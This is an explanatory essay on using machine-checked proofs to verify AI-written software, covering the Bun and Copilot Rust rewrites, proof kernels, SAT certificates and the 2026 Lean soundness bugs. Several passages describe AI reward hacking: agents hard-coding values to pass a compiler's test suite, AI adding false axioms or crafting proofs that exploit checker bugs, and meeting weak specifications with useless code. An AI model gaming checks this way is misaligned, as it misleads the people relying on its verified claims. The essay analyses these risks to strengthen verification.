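# Using formal proof to verify AI-written software and AI decisions that are too large for people to check

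## Why AI output needs machine checking, and what formal verification offers

Formal verification means proving, by a method a machine can check, that a system has a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers. The system may be a computer program, a chip design, a mathematical argument or a decision made under written rules. For decades formal verification was rare in software engineering, because people had to write the proofs by hand and a proof could take far longer to write than the program. AI systems now write programs, proofs and plans that nobody could read in full, so people need some other reason to trust them. The same systems can also write the proofs that verification requires, which reduces the work people have to do by hand.

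### Two rewrites and the time it takes to read them

The size of the problem is easy to see in software, where anyone can count lines. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It was written mostly in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of that code, excluding comments, to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it. He supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. At peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

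GitHub's rewrite was slower and involved more people. The Copilot runtime, the program behind GitHub's AI coding agent, manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes porting it to 800,000 lines of Rust, a job that was not affordable before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port took about three and a half months, about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub estimated that a whole team without agents would have needed a year or two.

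Suppose a reviewer carefully reads 200 lines an hour, six hours a day, 230 days a year. Simple code would go faster, and code that manages memory by hand would go much slower. At the assumed rate, the Bun change would take 5,046 hours to read, or about three years and eight months, and GitHub's 800,000 lines would take nearly three years. To keep pace with Claude's peak speed, Sumner would have needed 390 such reviewers reading at once. Even a reviewer ten times faster would need 84 working days to read the Bun change, which took 11 days to write. Fifty reviewers at the original rate could split the work and finish in under a month, but none of them would have read all the code, and some faults appear only when distant parts interact.

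So nobody read it all. On Bun, two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change without the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner spot-checked these reviewers and read a lot of the code himself, alongside the Zig original. At GitHub, the team relied on automated tests and human review, and split the work into 128 batches, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An average batch therefore held over 6,000 lines, which would take about 31 hours to read at the rate above. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines.

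The flow of AI-written changes continues after the rewrite is done. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical look at the project, Lockwood (2026) found that the number of open changes proposed by Bun's bot account rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27, or by about 67 a day. Someone may have read a proposal that is still open, so the count is only a rough sign of a backlog. Some engineers have changed their advice in response. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws earlier advice to review every generated line. Osmani now asks for some review of every change and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it, and adds that whatever replaces reading must justify the trust that reading used to provide.

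### One function, checked three ways

On one Linux machine, Bun's test suite ran 60,624 tests, which made well over a million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when the suite passed on all six platforms. He has since counted 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and that the port broke, and the team has fixed them all.

One of the 19 is small enough to show how review, testing and proof differ. Computers often store text in units of two bytes, so Bun has to group bytes into pairs. When the number of bytes was odd, the Zig code ignored the leftover byte, but the Rust routine that replaced it crashed the whole process. The core of the job can be written as a function, *pairs*, that takes a list of bytes and returns a list of pairs, dropping a last byte that has no partner.

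A reviewer who reads the function and thinks about what it does can catch any kind of fault, including one that nobody had thought to ask about. But review depends on attention, and here the faulty version looked much like the correct one. Two AI reviewers had read every line of the port and missed the fault.

A tester runs the function on chosen inputs. Given the bytes 1, 2, 3, 4, it should return (1, 2) and (3, 4). If it does, the tester knows it works for that list. The version that crashes on odd lengths passes this test and every other test with an even number of bytes. Apparently, no test in Bun's suite tried an odd length on this path. Testing every case is impractical because there are about 18 quintillion lists of exactly eight bytes, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

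A proof starts from a statement, such as "for every list of *n* bytes, *pairs* doesn't crash and returns a list of exactly *n*/2 pairs, rounded down." The proof of this statement has three cases.

- If *n* is 0, the function returns an empty list, and half of 0 is 0.
- If *n* is 1, the function drops the byte and returns an empty list. Half of 1, rounded down, is 0.
- If *n* is 2 or more, the function makes one pair from the first two bytes and then treats the remaining *n* − 2 bytes in the same way. If the statement holds for *n* − 2 bytes, the result has one pair more than (*n* − 2)/2 rounded down, which is *n*/2 rounded down.

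Every length is either 0 or 1 or comes from one of these by adding twos, so the statement holds for every list. The same proof fails for the crashing version at *n* = 1. Nobody had to think of testing a list of odd length, because a proof about every list has to cover that case.

However, the guarantee covers only the stated property. A useless function that returned the right number of pairs, all of them (0, 0), would satisfy it too. A better statement would also require the pairs, written out in order, to reproduce the original bytes, except possibly the last one.

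### What a verified claim rests on

The statement about *pairs* is a *specification*, a precise account of what a program or decision must satisfy. For a machine to check the argument, someone has to write the function, the specification and the three cases in a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing and checking definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. In Lean, the whole example fits in about a dozen lines.

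The *kernel* is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. (It is different from an operating system's kernel.) In the third case above, the kernel confirms that the sum equals *n*/2 rounded down, using only rules it already has. It applies the same rules whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

An *axiom* is a statement accepted without proof. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, has the axiom that adding 1 to a whole number never gives 0. An AI system could cheat by adding a false axiom. Suppose it is stuck on the crashing version of *pairs* and declares as an axiom that every list of bytes has an even length. It can then complete the proof without dealing with lists of odd length. The kernel would correctly check every step, but the proof would be worthless because the axiom is false. Anyone who relies on a proof should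 therefore check which axioms it uses.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A checker that accepted a proof of 0 = 1 would be unsound, and that one error would make every statement provable, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A sound checker may still reject a clumsy proof of a true statement.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the verified claim to hold. For *pairs* it includes the kernel, the axioms, the specification, the compiler that turns the function into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. Another of Bun's regressions shows why the compiler belongs on the list. It involved an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if some condition fails. In the Zig code, the assertion's condition ran in every version of the program. The Rust form that Claude chose is left out of the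 release build, the version that users get, along with any work done inside the condition. One such condition registered a file with the part of Bun that refreshes a web page while a developer edits it, so the developers' build worked and the release build broke. Even a flawless proof about the developers' build would have been about a different program from the one users ran.

### The proposal

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. His argument in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) is mainly about cost. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had proved correct in Isabelle by 2009. It had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Most companies would rather live with their bugs than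 pay for that much work, especially since users bear much of the cost of the bugs. At seL4's ratios, a proof for the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust in Bun would take about 18 million lines and 1,800 person-years.

Language models could make proof less expensive, and Kleppmann thinks proof suits them unusually well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Nobody needs to read the 18 million lines. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a checked proof to handwritten code, and expects that people would stop looking at such code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. When he wrote, specialists still had to guide the models, and he expected full automation within a few years. Progress since then has been quick. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties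 for 123 open-source software libraries, and in November a 17-million-line proof made with AI settled the Riemann Hypothesis.

The comparison with compilers partly holds. A checked proof is better in one respect, because its reader need not trust the AI at all, whereas a programmer has to trust the whole compiler. But a compiler starts from a program that already determines what the machine code should do, and a specification usually determines much less, as the statement about the number of pairs did. People can safely stop reading the code only if the specification includes everything they would have checked for. Kleppmann anticipates this problem and says the challenge will move to the specification, which he considers far easier to write than a proof.

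Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean and so has a stake in formal verification, warns in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI is producing code faster than anyone can check it, and that the problem will get worse "unless verification scales with generation". Existing checks already missed serious bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. Tests are even less reliable when an AI system writes code to pass them. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It contained values hard-coded to satisfy the test suite, and such code fails when the inputs change.

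De Moura wants to rely instead on a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, with independent versions in other languages as a cross-check. Nothing else, including the AI, would need to be trusted. The checker should be open source, and the company that sells the AI should not control it. As a shortcut to a specification, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always agree. A rewrite of existing software already has something close to such a specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do, although Engineer's Codex notes that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour.

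De Moura's strongest example is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte. Claude added the size limit to complete the proof, and de Moura expects such limits to disappear as the tools improve.

De Moura also writes that a proof cannot be gamed, which is true, but the method as a whole can be if the specification is weak. An AI system that hard-codes answers to pass a test could also look for the easiest program that meets a weak specification, such as one that returns the pairs of zeros described above.

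The proposal therefore depends on three questions: is the checker right, is the statement right, and does the statement cover what matters?

A checker is itself a program, so it can have bugs that make it unsound. A small kernel makes these bugs easier to find but doesn't rule them out.

The second question is whether the formal statement means what people intended. If a definition contains a mistake, a checker can correctly accept a proof of a theorem that differs from the one people had in mind. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, which no checker can settle. He answers that a public specification leaves the dispute open but at least lets everyone see what the designers chose.

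The third can fail even when the first two go well. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test, but whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. An attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. The library could be proved to always return the right answer and still have this leak. Trying to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would expose the leak, if somebody had thought to include timing in the specification.

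## How a small checker can certify a proof of any length

A proof checker can be short even when the proofs it checks are enormous, because it tests one step at a time for whether a rule allows it, without having to follow the argument as a whole. If the rules are sound, passing every test is enough to guarantee the conclusion.

### A logic small enough to check by hand

The toy logic has only one kind of statement, "*n* is even", where *n* is a whole number. It has one axiom and two rules.

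- *Zero* (the axiom): 0 is even.
- *Step*: from "*n* is even", conclude "*n* + 2 is even".
- *Sum*: from "*m* is even" and "*n* is even", conclude "*m* + *n* is even".

A proof is a numbered list of statements. Each line names a rule and the earlier lines the rule applies to. Here is a proof that 10 is even.

1. 0 is even. (*Zero*)
2. 2 is even. (*Step*, line 1)
3. 4 is even. (*Sum*, lines 2 and 2)
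4. 8 is even. (*Sum*, lines 3 and 3)
5. 10 is even. (*Sum*, lines 4 and 2)

Line 1 matches the axiom. For line 2, the checker looks up line 1, adds 2 to 0 and gets 2, as claimed. For line 3 it adds 2 and 2, for line 4 it adds 4 and 4, and for line 5 it adds 8 and 2. All the sums agree, so the proof passes. The verdict would have been the same with a nonsense word in place of "even", because the checker doesn't use the word's meaning.

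Suppose the author adds a sixth line, "7 is even (*Sum*, lines 2 and 5)". The sum is 12, so the checker rejects the line. It would also reject "100 is even (*Sum*, lines 5 and 5)", because 10 and 10 make 20. Although 100 is even, the author has left out the lines needed to prove it.

A programmer could write this checker in about twenty lines of code, and the same code would work for a proof of five lines or five billion, though a longer proof would take longer to check.

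### Why valid steps give a true conclusion

A rule *preserves truth* if it never leads from true statements to a false one. If the axioms are true and every rule preserves truth, then by induction on the line number, every line of a proof that passes the check is true.

- Line 1 has no earlier lines to use, so it must be an axiom, and the axioms are true.
- Suppose lines 1 to *k* are all true. Line *k* + 1 is either an axiom, and so true, or follows by a rule from some of the lines before it. Those lines are true and the rule preserves truth, so line *k* + 1 is true as well.

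The conclusion is the last line, so it is true, however many lines the proof has. Doubt doesn't build up as the proof gets longer, the way it would if each step were only probably right.

LibreTexts' *Soundness*, a chapter of a logic textbook by Leary and Kristiansen, proves the same theorem for a full logic and lists five requirements. Three make the check mechanical: an algorithm can recognise an axiom, an algorithm can recognise a correct use of a rule, and each rule uses only finitely many premises. The other two are that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. No checker tests these two while it runs, so the designers of the logic have to establish them, but only once for all later proofs.

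One bad rule can make the checker accept proofs of false statements. Suppose someone adds a rule *Half* to the toy logic that lets a proof's author conclude "*n*/2 is even" from "*n* is even". The rule gives true results for 4, 8 and 12, so a few tests might well miss the problem. But applied to line 2, it gives "1 is even", and the author can then use *Sum* to prove that 3, 5 and every other odd number is even.

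The argument also requires proofs with no missing steps, and ordinary mathematics rarely meets that standard. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, points to a gap in the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid took two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and assumed without proof that they meet. His axioms don't guarantee this, obvious as it looks in a drawing, so a checker would have rejected the proof at that step. The gap remained until Hilbert rebuilt the foundations of geometry more than two thousand years later.

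Every premise must also be visible. Mathematicians often assume something for the sake of argument, and a reader can lose track of which later lines depend on it. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, attaches to every theorem a list of the assumptions it still depends on. An author may assume that 0 = 1 and derive whatever follows, but the list for each result that depends on this assumption will include "0 = 1".

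### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Real proof assistants have to enforce all this while letting users write programs that build proofs automatically. Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, found a way to do this in the 1970s in a system called LCF. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that his early experiments stored every proof in full and kept running out of memory. Milner's solution used a programming language's type system, which prevents errors such as multiplying a number by a piece of text.

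Milner added a type called "theorem". Any program can create a number by writing 7, but only the functions in the kernel can create a theorem. For the toy logic, the kernel would contain three functions. *Zero* returns the theorem "0 is even", *step* takes a theorem about *n* and returns one about *n* + 2, and *sum* takes two theorems and returns a third. Users can write programs of any length that call these functions in any order. A program that tries to create the theorem "7 is even" directly will not run.

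This solved the memory problem, because the system no longer had to keep the proof. If a value of type "theorem" exists, some chain of kernel calls must have produced it. The induction argument still works if we take the theorems in the order the program made them. The manual entry for *type thm* in HOL, a descendant of LCF, describes the type as everything the rules can generate from the axioms.

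HOL Light's kernel has ten basic rules, which Harrison sets out in *HOL Light*. One of them, TRANS, takes the theorems *s* = *t* and *t* = *u* and returns *s* = *u*. Proving anything substantial by hand in such small steps would be almost unbearable, so users call larger procedures that take the steps for them. A procedure for arithmetic proves in one command that if |*c* − *a*| < *e* and |*b*| ≤ *d*, then |(*a* + *b*) − *c*| < *d* + *e*. Harrison wrote several dozen pages of code for this procedure, but nobody has to trust that code. A bug in it can't produce a false theorem, because only the kernel can create theorems. It can make the procedure stop with an error or return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, so users do need to read the statement it returns.

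They also have to trust the programming language. According to *QED at Large* (2020), the design reduces the soundness of the logic to the soundness of the language's type system. Code that gets around the type system can therefore get around the kernel too.

### Proofs as stored terms

Lean and Rocq keep the proof and check it afterwards. The idea goes back to Automath, a system that the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. A user wrote out a mathematical text, and a program checked each line against what came before. Lean and Rocq treat every statement as a type and every proof of it as a value of that type, an approach logicians call *propositions as types*.

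A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose *x* is a proof of "10 is even" and *f* is a proof of "if 10 is even, then 100 is even". Applying *f* to *x* gives *f*(*x*), a proof of "100 is even". This application corresponds to a basic rule of logic, that B follows from A and "if A then B". To check the proof, the kernel confirms that *x* has the type *f* takes as input. A compiler does the same check when a programmer passes a value to a function.

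The toy proof can be stored in the same way. The expression *step*(*zero*) is a proof that 2 is even; call it *t*. *sum*(*t*, *t*) is then a proof that 4 is even; call it *u*. The proof that 10 is even is *sum*(*sum*(*u*, *u*), *t*). Such expressions are called *proof terms*. A kernel checks a proof term by working out its type from the inside outwards and comparing that type with the theorem.

Proof terms take up space, which Milner wanted to avoid, but they allow a proof to be checked outside the program that made it. Lean can write a *proof export*, a plain data file containing the finished proof, which anyone can check with a separate program without running any of the author's code. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, listed 36 checkers for such files, some of them variants of one another. Its largest valid test is a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib, Lean's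 library of mathematics, which held more than 270,000 theorems in June 2026, according to a talk by Lean's developers. Lean's official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time to check the export, and the fastest checker needed 63 seconds.

### How small the checkers are

A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small checker guarantees the correctness of everything the assistant proves. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) applies this criterion to systems of both designs. HOL and Isabelle follow Milner's design and have a small kernel but no stored proofs, while Rocq has a small kernel and stores its proofs.

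HOL Light's kernel has 430 lines, by Hales's count. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in Rust, has under 5,000. *The State of Lean* (de Moura 2026) puts Lean's official kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for careful review, HOL Light's kernel would take about two hours to read, nanoda at most 25 and the official Lean kernel 40. Kernel code is dense, so a reviewer might go ten times slower, but even then the largest of the three would take 400 hours, compared with 5,046 hours to review Bun's move to Rust. People also need to review a kernel only once for all the proofs it checks, while each new rewrite would need its own review.

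*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes an even smaller kernel, a 234-line teaching checker in Python that covers much less mathematics. Lean's logic has more elaborate rules, including rules for computing inside a proof, so its kernel is longer.

### Anyone may look for the proof

Finding a proof can take years of thought or an enormous search, and no known method always succeeds, but checking one is mechanical. Since the kernel checks every proof the same way, whatever produced it, people can leave the search to an untrusted program, even one that guesses or produces false statements. A bad search program wastes time, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

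Proof assistants relied on this long before language models could write proofs. Isabelle's Sledgehammer command sends a goal to several outside provers. It removes type information to make the problem easier for them, which can introduce contradictions. Hales reports that MaLARea, a machine-learning program, "proved" every problem in Sledgehammer's test suite by repeatedly using one inconsistency it had found in the translated library, because that was the shortest route to every goal.

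Isabelle is safe from such proofs because it takes only the list of facts that the outside prover used, and a separate procedure builds a new proof from them through the kernel. If the outside proof relied on a contradiction that exists only in the translation, the rebuilding fails. In a test on 1,240 goals from existing Isabelle work, the method still produced complete, rebuilt proofs for 48% of them, with three outside provers running for two minutes each.

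An AI system that writes proofs can be treated like those provers, with one added precaution, because a Lean source file is a program that can run its own code while Lean processes it. De Moura describes a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted authors. A person supplies a file with the theorem to prove, and the AI supplies a file with its solution. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox and exports them to plain data. It then confirms that the solution proves exactly the stated theorem and uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to one or more kernels.

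According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a user must still assume that the sandbox is secure, the kernel is correct, and everything the theorem file imports is trustworthy. The user also must not have compiled the AI's file beforehand, because compiling it might have altered the theorem file to state an easier theorem.

### A 200-terabyte proof

SAT solvers are the most extreme case of untrusted search. These programs take a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and look for values that satisfy every condition. Anyone can quickly check the values a solver finds, but a report that none exist could be the result of a bug. Modern solvers therefore write a certificate, a step-by-step proof that no solution exists.

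Ronald Graham, an American mathematician, offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. It can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. They could not try every colouring, because the number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits.

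Since 3² + 4² = 5² and 5² + 12² = 13², the problem requires that 3, 4 and 5 are not all the same colour, and that 5, 12 and 13 aren't either. Suppose that, as one step of the proof, the solver adds the line "it can't be that 3 and 4 are red while 12 and 13 are blue". To check it, the checker assumes that 3 and 4 are red and that 12 and 13 are blue. Then 5 must be blue because 3 and 4 are red, but it must also be red because 12 and 13 are blue. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the line and can use it in later steps. The proof is complete when the checker reaches a contradiction without making any such assumption.

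The format also allows steps that don't follow from the earlier lines. Since red and blue are interchangeable, the solver can fix the colour of one number in advance, in this case 2,520. The line "2,520 is red" doesn't follow from the conditions, because 2,520 could be blue in a solution. But if any solution exists, swapping the colours where necessary gives one with 2,520 red. The induction argument still works if the property preserved at each step is having a solution, instead of truth: if the original problem has a solution, so does the list of conditions after every step. The final list contains a contradiction, so it has no solution, and therefore neither does the original problem.

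The solver split the problem into a million parts and finished in about two days on 800 processor cores, or roughly 35,000 processor hours. The time depended heavily on rules of thumb for choosing which number to colour next. The researchers expected the standard settings to take about 300,000 hours, and they adjusted the settings by hand until the estimate fell. They didn't have to justify the new settings mathematically, because a poor choice would only have made the search slower.

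The certificate was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. It was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of instructions from which anyone can regenerate the full proof. The proof establishes the theorem even though no person will ever read it and they call it "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that another group then checked the result with a program that had itself been proved correct. They first converted the proof into a more detailed format that needed less work at each step, which increased its size to 389 terabytes. The checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, less than a five-millionth of the size of the proof. But it ran for 2,608 processor days, while finding the proof again had taken only 508. Checking can therefore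 take longer than searching, but in this case it gave a much better reason to believe the answer.

Both checks started from the list of conditions, so neither could verify that the list correctly described Graham's question. Heule and colleagues kept the program that generated the list to 19 lines of C so that people could check the program by eye.

Hardware errors also limit very long checks. Cosmic rays and other disturbances occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. At the rate Hales uses for typical memory, a checker that held 67 megabytes for 2,608 days would suffer about 34 flips. Many servers correct most such errors automatically, and a flip can make the checker accept a false theorem only if the proof was already wrong and the flip hides the mistake. Running the check again on another machine makes that coincidence very unlikely.

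### Checking only a few places

A small random sample of steps would probably miss a single error in a proof this long. If exactly one of a proof's *N* steps is bad and a reader checks *k* different steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the bad one is *k*/*N*. For a proof of 17 million steps, a sample of 1,000 would find it about once in 17,000 tries, and a 95% chance would require checking 95% of the steps. Sampling works well when errors are common. If one step in a hundred were bad, 1,000 checks would almost certainly find one. But a single bad step can make a proof worthless, as the rule *Half* did, even if every later step is valid.

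The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which computer scientists proved in 1992, shows that an author can rewrite a formal proof so that a few random checks are enough. The rewritten proof is longer, but the checker reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the original was. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, anything the author writes fails each round of checks with a probability of at least one half. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of accepting such a proof is below one in a million.

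The method spreads each error over almost the whole text. For any list of 1,000 numbers, exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less has those numbers as its values at the points 1 to 1,000. (The arithmetic is done modulo a prime a little above a million, which keeps the values small.) The polynomial is then evaluated at a million points. Changing one number in the original list gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 999 points, so at least 999,001 of the million values change.

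The PCP construction similarly encodes the steps of a proof and the rules that connect them, so that a broken rule affects a large share of the places a reader might check. Since a dishonest author could write anything, further random checks test whether the text has the form of such an encoding.

The theorem assumes that the text is fixed before the reader chooses where to look. Cryptographers found a way to enforce this without sending the whole text. The author first publishes a short fingerprint of the encoded proof, then reveals only the entries selected at random, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. The result is a *succinct proof*, which may be under a kilobyte and which a laptop can often check in a fraction of a second. It gives a weaker guarantee than a kernel because it leaves a tiny chance of error and assumes that nobody can forge the fingerprints.

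People use succinct proofs mainly to certify computations. If a company runs a program on its own servers, it can prove to a customer that this program, on this input, gave this output, and the customer doesn't have to rerun it. The proof doesn't show that the program is correct. For example, the company could give a valid succinct proof that the useless version of *pairs* described earlier, which returns only zeros, returned (0, 0) and (0, 0) for the bytes 1, 2, 3, 4.

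The certified program can itself be a proof checker. A succinct proof would then show that a particular kernel had accepted a particular theorem, and a reader could confirm this on a phone without storing any of the original proof. The reader would still have to trust that the kernel is sound.

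## When the proof checker itself has bugs

Most bugs in a proof checker's kernel are tolerable because the user notices when the kernel crashes, runs out of memory or rejects a valid proof. A soundness bug is much harder to notice because the kernel accepts an invalid proof and reports success. People rarely found such bugs in Lean before 2026, when language models became good at looking for them.

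### From one false theorem to all of them

Proof assistants have a built-in statement called *False*, which should have no proof. People looking for soundness bugs try to prove it, because every other statement then follows. For example, a kernel that has accepted both "7 is even" and "7 is not even" would also accept a proof that "this program never crashes", whether or not that is true.

1. 7 is even. (Accepted)
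2. Either 7 is even or this program never crashes. (From line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is)
3. 7 is not even. (Accepted)
4. This program never crashes. (From lines 2 and 3, because line 3 rules out one of the two possibilities)

Lines 2 and 4 use valid rules, but the program could still crash every time it starts. A bug in a rarely used feature of the logic is therefore as serious as a bug in a basic rule.

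When someone finds such a bug, earlier proofs that never used the faulty code remain valid, and anyone who kept them can recheck them with the repaired kernel. The risk is to people who accept proofs from an author with a reason to cheat. An AI system might have such a reason if its trainers reward it for every accepted proof.

### What AI systems found in 2026

In 2026, people found bugs in Lean's official kernel within a short period. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that they also found bugs in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants during that time.

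Lean's official kernel had a good record. Carneiro (2024) noted in *Lean4Lean* that nobody had ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. On July 22, the developers of Lean 4 fixed a soundness bug in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator, which exports a proof and checks it separately.

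Three days later Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Both Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted Kumar's apparent disproof.

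The proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes much of the Lean developers' account. Lean lets users define one data type inside another, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one, and the translation dropped certain unused parts before the kernel had checked them. Nanoda did check those parts, but Kumar's proof passed a week-old version that failed to check a name elsewhere. That version accepted the expression that Lean never inspected.

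On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had publicly reported Nanoda's bug about a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection this time.

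The developers then searched the kernel for similar bugs. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), from August 10, lists twelve changes, five of which fix soundness bugs, including the two from July. One of the three new bugs could also get past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker as well.

Three more ways to prove False followed in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes the causes.

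- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. But the kernel's test for equality misses some true equalities, so its answers came to depend on the order of the questions, and a crafted proof could exploit the disagreement. An OpenAI agent built two such proofs, and nanoda rejected both.
- One check answered "no" in a situation where it should have rejected the proof. Nanoda had the same fault.
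- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for programs written in Lean, counts how many places use each piece of data. A proof could push this counter past its maximum and corrupt the memory, given a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe.

All three required a deliberately constructed input, so anyone was unlikely to trigger them by accident. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsense proof that also had to be deliberately constructed. Lean accepted it because of a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

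### How much a second checker adds

The standard advice is to run several checkers written by different people. Suppose each one would wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent. Two checkers would then both accept a false proof one time in a million, and all three would do so one time in a billion if a third were added.

Independence means that when one checker fails, the next is no more likely to fail than usual. The Lean bugs of that summer give a rough idea of how far real checkers are from this. The August and September notes describe five bugs, excluding those that needed a malicious program running alongside the kernel and those that Comparator would have stopped. Nanoda also had one of the five. If one failure in five is shared, two checkers together accept a false proof one time in 5,000, which is 200 times as often as one in a million. Five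 cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share would have to be tiny for multiplying the two failure rates to give the right answer.

Some checkers share bugs because they share code. The Lean Kernel Arena page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Mario Carneiro's checker as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". That checker also had the Collatz bug. Other checkers are forks of nanoda, including the one on the Arena page *Checker "sonanoda"*. Even people who write a checker from scratch have little to follow except the official kernel. In a Lean Kernel Arena discussion in February, Breitner, who maintains the benchmark, said that the specification for outside checkers was unclear and asked whether it was just whatever the official kernel does.

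Separate programmers also make the same mistakes because some parts of the job are harder than others. The Lean Kernel Arena tests its 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accept at least one of them, for a total of 29 wrong verdicts. Six of the nine accept the same invalid proof. If the errors fell at random, the chance of this happening with any of the 97 proofs would be about one in 100,000. Two pairs among the six are versions of the same program, so four different programs share the fault.

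Deliberate search undermines the calculation more than shared bugs do. The checkers are public, so an attacker can test proofs on them privately and publish only what passes. If each attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a false proof past both checkers, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI system that repairs and resubmits its proofs all day could make that many attempts without anyone intending an attack.

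The Lean developers argue that independent checking still works, since Kumar's proof needed bugs in two different programs. They are right that the second checker made the fraud harder. That checker, nanoda, would have stopped the proof if everyone had been running its latest version, so the advice now includes keeping every checker up to date. Using more checkers also brings more false alarms. Lean4lean rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, and anyone who required every checker to accept a proof would have to work out, after each rejection, whether the proof or the checker was wrong.

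### How much belongs in the kernel

The Collatz episode revived an old argument between designers of proof assistants. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson complained that Lean's kernel does too many jobs. Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.

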